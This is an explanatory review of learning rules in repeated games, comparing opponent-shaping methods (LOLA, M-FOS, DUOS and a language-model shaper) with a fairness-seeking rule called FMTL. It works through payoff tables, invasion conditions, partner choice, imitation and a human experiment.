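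In the donation game, a naive partner's next learning step makes it more cooperative only if the player's reciprocity exceeds c/b, Wolfe and Plotkin's reciprocity threshold. A naive learner ignores this effect of its reciprocity, but a LOLA learner counts it as a benefit, which can lead it to reciprocate. Pairs of LOLA learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma tend to arrive at something close to tit-for-tat, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says surprised the researchers.

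LOLA looks only one step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a rule that looks further. It treats a whole learning process as one long game, in which each move is a choice of strategy for the next repeated game, and trains a neural network to maximize its total payoff over 100 such moves. The network needs no model of how the partner learns, but in these games it receives the partner's current strategy as input.

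Lu and colleagues report each rule's payoffs against naive learners and against itself. Their prisoner's dilemma (R = −1, S = −3, T = 0, P = −2) is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 2 subtracted from every payoff. The table shows the payoffs with the 2 added back, which leaves A and B unchanged. It also includes their game of Chicken (R = 0, S = −1, T = 1, P = −100), which has the same payoff ranking as a snowdrift game.

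| Rule and game | Rule against itself | Rule against naive | Naive against rule | Two naive learners | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, donation game | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| M-FOS, donation game | 0.99 | 1.49 | −0.14 | 0.02 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| LOLA, Chicken | −85.96 | 0.94 | −0.97 | 0.00 | −84.99 | 0.94 |
| M-FOS, Chicken | −0.01 | 0.97 | −1.03 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 0.97 |

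LOLA and M-FOS both displace naive learners in the donation game, but in different ways. LOLA spreads mainly by bringing about cooperation. A naive learner earns 0.48 against LOLA, compared with 0.02 against another naive learner, and the LOLA learner earns modestly more than its naive partner.

M-FOS exploits its partner. It first plays something like tit-for-tat until the partner cooperates, then alternates between an extortionate strategy and defection. A naive learner changes its strategy too gradually to keep up, so it continues to cooperate after cooperation no longer benefits it. It ends up with a payoff of −0.14, less than the 0 it could guarantee itself by always defecting. The rule that McAvoy and colleagues built to earn twice as much as its partner was milder, leaving a selfish learner with 0.59.

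### What two exploiters earn together

The M-FOS rows combine results from two training procedures. Lu and colleagues trained the network against naive learners to obtain the mixed payoffs. For the payoff of M-FOS against itself, they gradually replaced the naive partners with other M-FOS learners during training. A network trained only against naive learners might do much worse against a copy of itself.

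M-FOS would still take over in the donation game. The two players' total payoff there is never negative, because each act of cooperation adds b − c to it. Two learners with the same rule therefore average at least 0 each, so A is at least 0 − (−0.14) = 0.14. The same argument does not show that a second version of M-FOS, which Lu and colleagues trained with a genetic algorithm, would take over. Naive learners earned 0.31 against that version, so A would be negative if two copies of it earned 0 against each other.

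Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired exploiters with their own copies in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Their prisoner's dilemma has R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. M-FOS trained against naive learners earned 3.88 against a naive partner, while the partner earned 1.08. They rescale each rule's payoff against itself so that the best entrant in their tournament scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Two M-FOS learners scored 0.005 on this scale, even less than the 0.031 scored by two naive learners.

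Bounds on the payoffs are enough to predict the result. No pair of identical learners can average less than 1 or more than 3 in this game, so A is at least 1 − 1.08 = −0.08 and B is at least 3.88 − 3 = 0.88. M-FOS would therefore make up more than nine tenths of the population, and possibly all of it. Yet M-FOS learners would earn no more from each other than the naive learners had earned before. M-FOS spreads by exploiting naive learners, and the gain disappears once few of them are left.

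In Chicken, exploiting naive learners can keep a rule from spreading widely. A LOLA learner tends to drive straight, expecting its partner to learn to swerve. This works against a naive learner, but two LOLA learners usually crash. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each learner assumes that it can shape the other without adapting itself. Since A is about −85 and B only 0.94, LOLA can invade a population of naive learners but stops at a share of about 1%.

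### Shaping with language models and discovered rules

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested shaping in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with a small language model, Gemma 2, as both players. The naive player updated its parameters after every 20 rounds to raise its own payoff. The shaper updated only after five of these 20-round blocks and received a running count of the outcomes. Its training therefore rewarded moves that influenced what the partner learned. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, the trained shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10. Two naive players earned 1.00 each.

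Garcia Segura and colleagues pair shapers only with naive players, so one of the four payoffs, that of shapers playing each other, is missing. Two shapers must average at least 1 each in this game, however. A is therefore at least 0.90 and B is 2.96, so shapers would displace naive players. The population's average payoff would then equal the missing payoff, which could be anywhere from 1 (mutual defection) to 3 (mutual cooperation).

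The same method produced cooperation in a stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. Naive pairs averaged 1.30, and 90% of them settled on hunting hare. When a shaper played a naive learner, both earned 3.96. B is therefore 2.66, while A cannot exceed 0.04 because no pair can average more than 4. As with FMTL in the donation game, the new rule gains its whole advantage by helping selfish partners, who benefit as much as it does. If two shapers earned slightly less than 3.96 each, some naive players would survive.

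Whether a shaper cooperates or exploits depends partly on the game. A shaper that maximizes only its own payoff gains nothing by exploiting its partner in a stag hunt, because no outcome gives it a higher payoff than mutual cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can gain by exploiting its partner, unless the partner can make exploitation unprofitable.

A single rule can also do both. Lee and colleagues used an automated search to find DUOS, an update rule that uses only a player's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. In their prisoner's dilemma, DUOS earned 2.93 against itself and 3.96 against a naive learner, which earned 0.90. A is therefore 2.03, and B is at least 0.96 because two naive learners average at most 3. Since both are positive, DUOS takes over.

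By the end of a run in which a DUOS learner played a naive learner, the naive learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and the DUOS learner in 16%. When two DUOS learners met, they cooperated in more than 99% of the final rounds. Exploiting naive learners therefore helps DUOS to invade, but a population that has adopted DUOS cooperates almost fully.

DUOS exploits naive learners by continually changing its strategy. When Lee and colleagues repeated the matches with DUOS's final strategy fixed from the start, the naive partner cooperated in only 14% of the rounds in the last match. A selfish learner that stopped revising its strategy, or revised it in much larger steps, might be harder to exploit in this way.

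Copies of DUOS cooperated with each other partly because they were trained to maximize their joint payoff. In 40% of the initial training, DUOS played against itself, and Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of the two payoffs. Maximizing that average is the same as maximizing the joint payoff, which is one of FMTL's two aims. This self-play also gave DUOS practice against its own copies, which the exploitative version of M-FOS lacked.

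The same DUOS rule, without further training, also displaces naive learners in a version of Chicken with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0. It earns 2.92 against itself and 3.51 against a naive learner, which earns 1.74. A is therefore 2.92 − 1.74 = 1.18. B is at least 3.51 − 3 = 0.51, because two naive learners can average at most 3 each.

Selection among learning rules can therefore favour a rule that cooperates with everyone, one that cooperates only with its own kind, or one that cooperates with hardly anyone. None of these studies pairs a shaper with an FMTL learner, so we cannot tell from their payoffs which would win. The payoffs also don't account for the effort of training a shaper, which could be considerable. M-FOS and DUOS trained for a long time before they met the partners in these contests, whereas FMTL follows a fixed procedure from the first step.

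### Fast and slow learners

Selection might also act on learning speed, since Wolfe and Plotkin's selfish gradient learners end up cooperating only if their learning rates vary enough. Their simulations keep each learner's rate fixed and don't provide the four payoffs the test needs.

Once a population with varied learning rates has converged on generous tit-for-tat, fast and slow learners use nearly the same strategy and earn nearly the same payoff, so selection based on payoffs at the end of learning would hardly affect learning rates. Fast learners probably earn more during learning, at least at first. Every population begins by becoming less forgiving, because that raises each learner's payoff, and fast learners make this change sooner. If selection depended on these early gains, it could reduce the variation in learning rates that made cooperation possible.

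## What the result assumes about learners and partners

The simulations give FMTL favourable conditions. Every learner has a tolerance for inequality that suits the game, never misjudges a candidate strategy and keeps the same partner until learning ends. Selfish learning is the only rival in the population. Relaxing some of these conditions would probably matter little, but relaxing others could reverse the result.

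### Tuning the tolerance for inequality

FMTL has a parameter, σ, that selfish learning lacks. For most games, McAvoy and colleagues chose σ to maximize a_FS, which directly raises B and makes it easier for a rare FMTL learner to invade.

They reply that a single value, σ = 0.25, gives qualitatively similar results in all the main examples, although the payoffs are not the best possible. They report no success rates or learning thresholds for this value. In the donation game, it would probably make the learner lose more while it waits for a selfish partner to cooperate. The learner's typical loss to a constant defector grows in proportion to σ, from about 0.04 per round at σ = 0.1 to 0.10 at σ = 0.25. FMTL might then need more than 60 learning steps before it can invade, unless the extra tolerance also brings cooperation sooner.

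A fixed σ is also a different relative tolerance in different games, because σ is measured in units of payoff. The largest possible payoff gap is 3 in the donation game and 10 in the prisoner's dilemma with T = 9, so a σ of 0.25 is 8% of the largest gap in the first game and 2.5% in the second. FMTL still does well in both, which suggests that it does not need a finely adjusted tolerance.

Selection could also help tune σ. If σ varied among learners, a rare FMTL learner in a selfish population would do best with the σ that maximizes a_FS, which is the criterion the study used. Once FMTL was common, selection would favour the σ with the highest payoff against other FMTL learners, which could be different.

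### What a learner has to know

An FMTL learner has to judge how a change would affect both players' payoffs. McAvoy and colleagues argue that it needs to know only whether the change would be an improvement, not the size of the effect or its partner's strategy.

This reply covers the decision to accept or reject a candidate. To choose between its two tests, an FMTL learner also needs to know the size of the current payoff gap. It can work out the gap from past rounds if it sees its partner's moves and knows what they are worth to both players. In the donation game, it could count how often each player cooperates.

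The direction of an effect is still difficult to judge in practice. Suppose two players each cooperate in a random half of the rounds, and one tests a change by playing it for 1,000 rounds and comparing the result with the previous 1,000. If a selfish learner cuts its cooperation by five percentage points, its payoff rises by 0.05 on average, but chance differences between the two trials are typically just as large, so it would get the sign wrong about 16% of the time. An FMTL learner needs more information because it judges by joint payoff, but it would be wrong only about 6% of the time when testing five points more cooperation. The error rates differ because the partner's moves count twice as much as the learner's own in the learner's payoff (b = 2, c = 1), so chance variation in them obscures the effect of the change more than it does in the joint payoff, where both players' moves count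 equally.

Mistakes could help selfish learning. Real players could not reliably tell a tie from a small gain, so selfish learners might sometimes accept ties, which could let a selfish pair drift out of mutual defection. This would raise a_SS and reduce B. McAvoy and colleagues note that their acceptance threshold of 10⁻¹² can represent limits on what players can distinguish, but it is too small to test the effect of realistic errors.

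### Games with unequal players

Equal payoffs are a poor measure of fairness when one player's cooperation is worth more than the other's. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1, while X's cooperation raises Y's payoff by 2 and Y's raises X's by 5. If both always cooperate, X gets 4 per round and Y gets 1, for a total of 5. FMTL's fairness test would treat this outcome as very unequal. For their payoffs to be equal, X has to cooperate twice as often as Y. The best equal outcome is for X to cooperate in every round and Y in half of them, which gives each player an average of 1.5 per round, for a total of 3.

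McAvoy and colleagues therefore modify the fairness test. The learner considers what would happen if the two players exchanged strategies, and tries to reduce

½|π_X(p, q) − π_X(q, p)| + ½|π_Y(p, q) − π_Y(q, p)|.

Here π_X(q, p) is what X would earn if the two players swapped strategies. In this donation game, the formula equals 4.5 times the difference between the two cooperation rates, so full cooperation counts as perfectly fair. Ordinary FMTL already did much better against a selfish learner than another selfish learner did. The modified version reached full cooperation in more than 99% of 100,000 runs.

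The modified test needs more information. A player can try out a change to its own strategy alone, but it needs its partner's help to try out an exchange of strategies. Without that help, it has to know the partner's strategy or use a shortcut, such as comparing cooperation rates. The test also treats equal effort as fair, and a player in Y's position might object that X ends up with four times as much.

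The method works only in games that McAvoy and colleagues call "weakly asymmetric", where the players' actions can be matched so that both rank the outcomes in the same way. One example is a couple who want to go out together, but one prefers a fight and the other prefers a different event. Going to the fight is a preference for one and a concession for the other, so the matching has to pair each partner's preferred event with the other's. Many unequal games have no such matching. The study also reports only how pairs fare, so it remains open whether the modified rule would displace selfish learning in a population.

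### Changing partners

FMTL benefits more from the assumption that partners stay together than from any of the assumptions above. An FMTL learner gives up payoff to change one partner's behaviour and recovers the loss only if that partner stays. Selfish learners can do much better when they keep changing partners.

In McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin's simulations of a prisoner's dilemma, selfish learners in fixed pairs had an average payoff of little more than 1. They also simulated the same game with 1,000 learners who got a new random partner before every learning step. These learners reached an average payoff of 3, the highest possible.

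The learners' payoffs fell at first, as most of them moved towards always-defect. But a few reciprocators stayed close to tit-for-tat, and a learner that met one gained by cooperating more. In a fixed pair, this helps only the reciprocator's partner, but in a changing population each reciprocator pushes one learner after another towards cooperation, and those learners take their new strategies to other partners. Once defection was widespread, the reciprocators also gained by becoming more cooperative and more forgiving, and cooperation spread through the population.

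This threatens the case for FMTL, because if selfish learners already earn 3 from each other, no rule can raise their joint payoff, and a rule that never out-earns them cannot invade. FMTL could still have an advantage during the long early decline. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin found that payoffs came near the maximum after about 100,000 learning steps, or about a million when starting strategies were uniformly random. Those steps were much smaller than the ones in the FMTL simulations, so these counts cannot be compared directly with FMTL's threshold of 60. A proper test would put both rules in a population with changing partners. A fixed matrix of four payoffs would not be enough for that test, because each learner's payoff would depend on all its past partners and all of theirs.

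The success of changing partners has limits of its own:

- If every learner starts with always-defect, the population never leaves it. A single FMTL learner in a lasting pair usually can.
- Changing partners does not reliably bring the highest payoff in the prisoner's dilemma with P = 3 or the stag hunt with R = 4, where one-sided cooperation is worse for a pair than mutual defection.
- In the hero game, fixed selfish pairs do better, because it is hard to settle who takes which role when partners keep changing.
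- Groups have to be large enough, and the size needed depends on the game.

Each encounter covers few learning steps, but it is a repeated game lasting 10,000 rounds on average, which leaves plenty of time for reciprocity. Without reciprocity, changing partners at random does not help cooperation. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) studied selfish learners who have a single probability of cooperating and cannot respond to their partner's moves. These populations converged to defection whether players always switched partners or always stayed.

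Cooperation could grow when players stayed together only after both had cooperated, a rule known as Out-for-Tat. In a two-round interaction, a player who cooperates first is more likely to keep a cooperative partner than an uncooperative one. Compared with defecting, this raises the next partner's expected cooperation rate by the variance of cooperation rates in the population. With b and c as the benefit and cost of cooperation, selfish learners on average become more cooperative if

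b × variance > 2c.

If everyone cooperates at the same rate, the variance is zero and learners gain nothing by keeping a partner. In simulations with 1,000 learners, b = 3 and c = 0.1, the population split into a cooperative group and a defecting one. Partner choice can therefore raise what selfish learners earn from each other, but in these simulations many of them still defected.

The freedom to leave also means that a selfish partner could benefit from an FMTL learner's early cooperation and move on before the learner had adapted. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) analyse a similar situation in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*. Their players follow fixed sequences of moves, and an interaction starts again from the first move whenever the two players' moves differ. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, cooperation among patient players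 is stable only after a "hazing period" of at least two rounds of mutual defection. A player who defects in the third round gets 1, 1 and 5 before starting again, an average of 2.33, which is less than the 3 from continued cooperation. With only one round of hazing, the defector would repeatedly get 1 and 5, an average of 3, and so lose nothing by defecting.

FMTL has no hazing period. Its narrow tolerance limits how much it loses to any one partner, but it could lose that much again with every new partner. Russell and colleagues' players do not learn during an interaction, so their result does not show how large FMTL's total loss would be.

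### Learning by imitation

Players in the main model improve their strategies by testing small changes. Many people learn by copying others instead, so McAvoy and colleagues also simulated 100 players who do this. Each player picks a candidate to copy and a third player, and compares how the two of them do against the third player. A selfish imitator tends to copy the candidate if the candidate earns more. An FMTL imitator looks at either the joint payoff or the payoff gap, and chooses between them as an ordinary FMTL learner does. Each copied probability can be off by up to 0.01.

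McAvoy and colleagues ran this process for 10 million generations with different numbers of FMTL imitators. Both FMTL and selfish imitators earned more, on average, when more players used FMTL, and a selfish imitator would always have gained by switching. Even imitators who considered only joint payoff improved the outcome for everyone, whereas such learners are exploited in pairs.

This supports the claim that FMTL's aims can work with another way of learning, but it is weaker evidence that FMTL would spread. Players copy strategies across types, so a selfish imitator can adopt a strategy that FMTL imitators have shaped, and the two types' payoffs are highly correlated. As an invented example, suppose everyone earns 0.50 when half the players use FMTL, and 0.51 when one more player does. A selfish imitator who switched to FMTL would raise their own payoff by 0.01, but also everyone else's.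 Both types would still earn the same, so the replicator equation would leave their shares unchanged.

Imitation also depends on how well players can observe success. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* compares selfish imitators who know average payoffs with others who know only the payoff from the last round. Using only the last payoff reduced cooperation from 52% to 37% when the benefit b was three times the cost c, and from 98% to 51% when it was ten times the cost. A defector whose partner has just forgiven it earns b in that round, more than the b − c from mutual cooperation, so others copy it even if it usually earns little. Cooperation nearly recovered when players remembered two or three payoffs.

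People choosing between learning rules could make the same mistake. A selfish learner that has just exploited its partner would look more successful than it is on average. The problem should be small in the donation game once learning has finished, because an FMTL learner and its partner then earn the same in almost every round.

### A third learning rule

McAvoy and colleagues show that FMTL is stable against selfish learning, but a population could contain other rules. The most obvious danger is learners that seek only joint payoff. They cooperate readily with each other and probably with FMTL learners, so they could become common by chance in an FMTL population. Selfish learners could then exploit them.

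The following payoffs for the donation game illustrate this route back to selfish learning. The numbers are rounded, and the entries for joint-payoff learners are assumptions based on full cooperation and complete exploitation:

| Payoff to | Partner uses FMTL | Partner seeks joint payoff | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMTL | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint payoff alone | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Selfish learner | 1 | 2 | 0.06 |

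Without selfish learners, everyone earns 1 and selection favors neither joint-payoff learners nor FMTL learners. Let j be the share of joint-payoff learners and s the share of selfish learners. Selfish learners earn j − 0.94s more than FMTL learners, so a few of them can invade whenever any joint-payoff learners are present. But joint-payoff learners earn 2s less than FMTL learners, so their share relative to FMTL falls as selfish learning spreads. Selfish learners then lose the partners they exploit, and the share of FMTL learners recovers.

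Solving the replicator equation for these payoffs, with very few selfish learners at the start, gives the following peaks:

| Joint-payoff learners at the start | FMTL learners at the start | Largest share of selfish learners |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 10% | 53% |
| 99% | 1% | 83% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Selfish learning eventually declines again as long as some FMTL learners remain. If none remain, selfish learning takes over until FMTL reappears. Fixed strategies can go through a similar cycle. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, conditional cooperators sometimes drift towards being too forgiving, defectors invade, and strategies close to tit-for-tat later replace the defectors.

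A small supply of selfish learners would make this cycle less likely. If they made up 1% of the population, joint-payoff learners would earn 0.02 less than FMTL learners, which is enough to prevent a large drift in a big population. Selfish learners disappear slowly in the donation game, so their presence protects FMTL for a while.

To confirm the route, someone would have to measure the five payoffs that involve joint-payoff learners: what they earn with each of the three rules, and what FMTL and selfish learners earn with them. The comparisons with FMTL must be especially precise, because the drift would stop if joint-payoff learners were at even a small disadvantage, and they would spread by selection if they had a small advantage. An advantage is plausible at short learning horizons, where pairs of joint-payoff learners might reach full cooperation sooner because they never pause to even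 out payoffs.

### How people learn

To see whether people learn selfishly, McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in which 60 students each played 60 rounds against a fixed computer program. The students did not know what kind of opponent they had. The payoffs per round were R = €0.30, S = €0.00, T = €0.50 and P = €0.10. The strongly extortionate program held a student's gain above P to a third of the program's, and the strongly generous program held a student's shortfall from R to a third of the program's.

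Against either program, a participant earned most in the long run by always cooperating. Against the extortionate program, the payoff formula gives an average of about 19 cents per round for always cooperating and 10 cents for always defecting. Against the generous program, the figures are 30 and 22 cents. A selfish learner therefore gains slightly more by cooperating instead of defecting when the program is extortionate. A learner who dislikes unequal payoffs would cooperate with the generous program and defect against the extortionate one.

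| Program | Cooperation in the first three rounds | Cooperation in the last three rounds | Cooperation over all 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly generous | 31.3% | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| Strongly extortionate | 31.3% | 33.3% | 29.6% |

Participants learned to cooperate with the generous program but not with the extortionate one. In simulations, selfish learners came to cooperate equally well with both, whereas FMTL learners reached full cooperation only with the generous program. Milder versions of the two programs produced a smaller difference in cooperation (64.8% against 39.5% over all rounds), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

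These results are hard to reconcile with selfish learning as the model defines it, but FMTL is not the only rule that could explain them. A participant who copied the program's last move would also have cooperated with the generous program and stopped cooperating with the extortionate one, which never resumes cooperation after mutual defection. However, the difference between the programs disappeared when participants knew they were playing against a computer, which favours a concern for fairness over simple copying. The samples were small, with 28 people in the two strong treatments combined.

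The experiment provides evidence about how people learn, but it does not test whether one learning rule displaces another. The programs never changed their strategies, so participants who refused to cooperate with the extortionate program gave up as much as 9 cents per round and could not lead it to adopt a more generous strategy. In the model, FMTL spreads because such refusals can change what a partner learns.
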